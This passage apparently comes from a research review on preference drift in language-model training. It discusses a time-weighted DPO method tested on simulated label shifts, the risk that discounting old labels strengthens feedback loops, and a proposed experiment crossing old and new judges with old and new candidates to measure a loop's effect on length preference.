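The method worked well in the team's tests, which used only simulated drift. In one experiment, the labels gradually moved from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The weighted method predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt helped little. In other experiments, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and another supplied them afterwards. The weighted method's advantage reached about 20 points when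 the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, the two methods often did about equally well.

Suddenly reversing most labels is a much more drastic change than any in the Chatbot Arena votes, where choices between answers showed no trend in 2024. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also used the date of the switch to choose γ. A developer with real data wouldn't know that date and might not see a sudden switch.

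Discounting older labels could also strengthen a feedback loop. The newest labels usually concern answers from the newest model, so they would gain weight relative to labels on older or human-written answers. At γ = 0.95, reference data from the first round would have 1% of their original weight after 90 steps. A developer who relies on such data to preserve variety would need to exempt them from the discount.

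### Separating a loop from the passage of time

The Chatbot Arena result would be part of a closed loop if better models had made people stricter and the stricter votes had then trained later models. The study establishes neither step. Chen and colleagues propose testing the first by exposing people to stronger or weaker AI and then asking them to judge the same saved pairs. The experiment would also test the assumption in Wei and colleagues' model of selection that tastes follow what models produce. Schroeder and colleagues have already shown that a model's suggested labels can directly change the labels people give, but they studied only one round.

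None of the five studies followed one AI-labelled preference dataset through several generations of models. A developer could do this by saving the judge and the candidates from each generation and combining them in every way, with the prompts held fixed. Suppose these are the shares of comparisons that the longer answer wins:

| | Old candidates | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 50% | 56% |
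| New judge | 54% | 65% |

Changing only the judge adds 4 points, and changing only the candidates adds 6. If the effects were independent, changing both would add 10, but the table shows 15. The extra 5 points appear only when the new judge scores the new candidates, perhaps because both learned the same habits from the previous generation.

That would still not prove that a loop caused the increase, because the new judge's tendencies might have come from other training data. The developer would also have to train a version of the new judge without any output from the previous generation and use it to label the new candidates. If the longer answer then won 60% of the time instead of 65%, the loop would have added 5 points through the judge.
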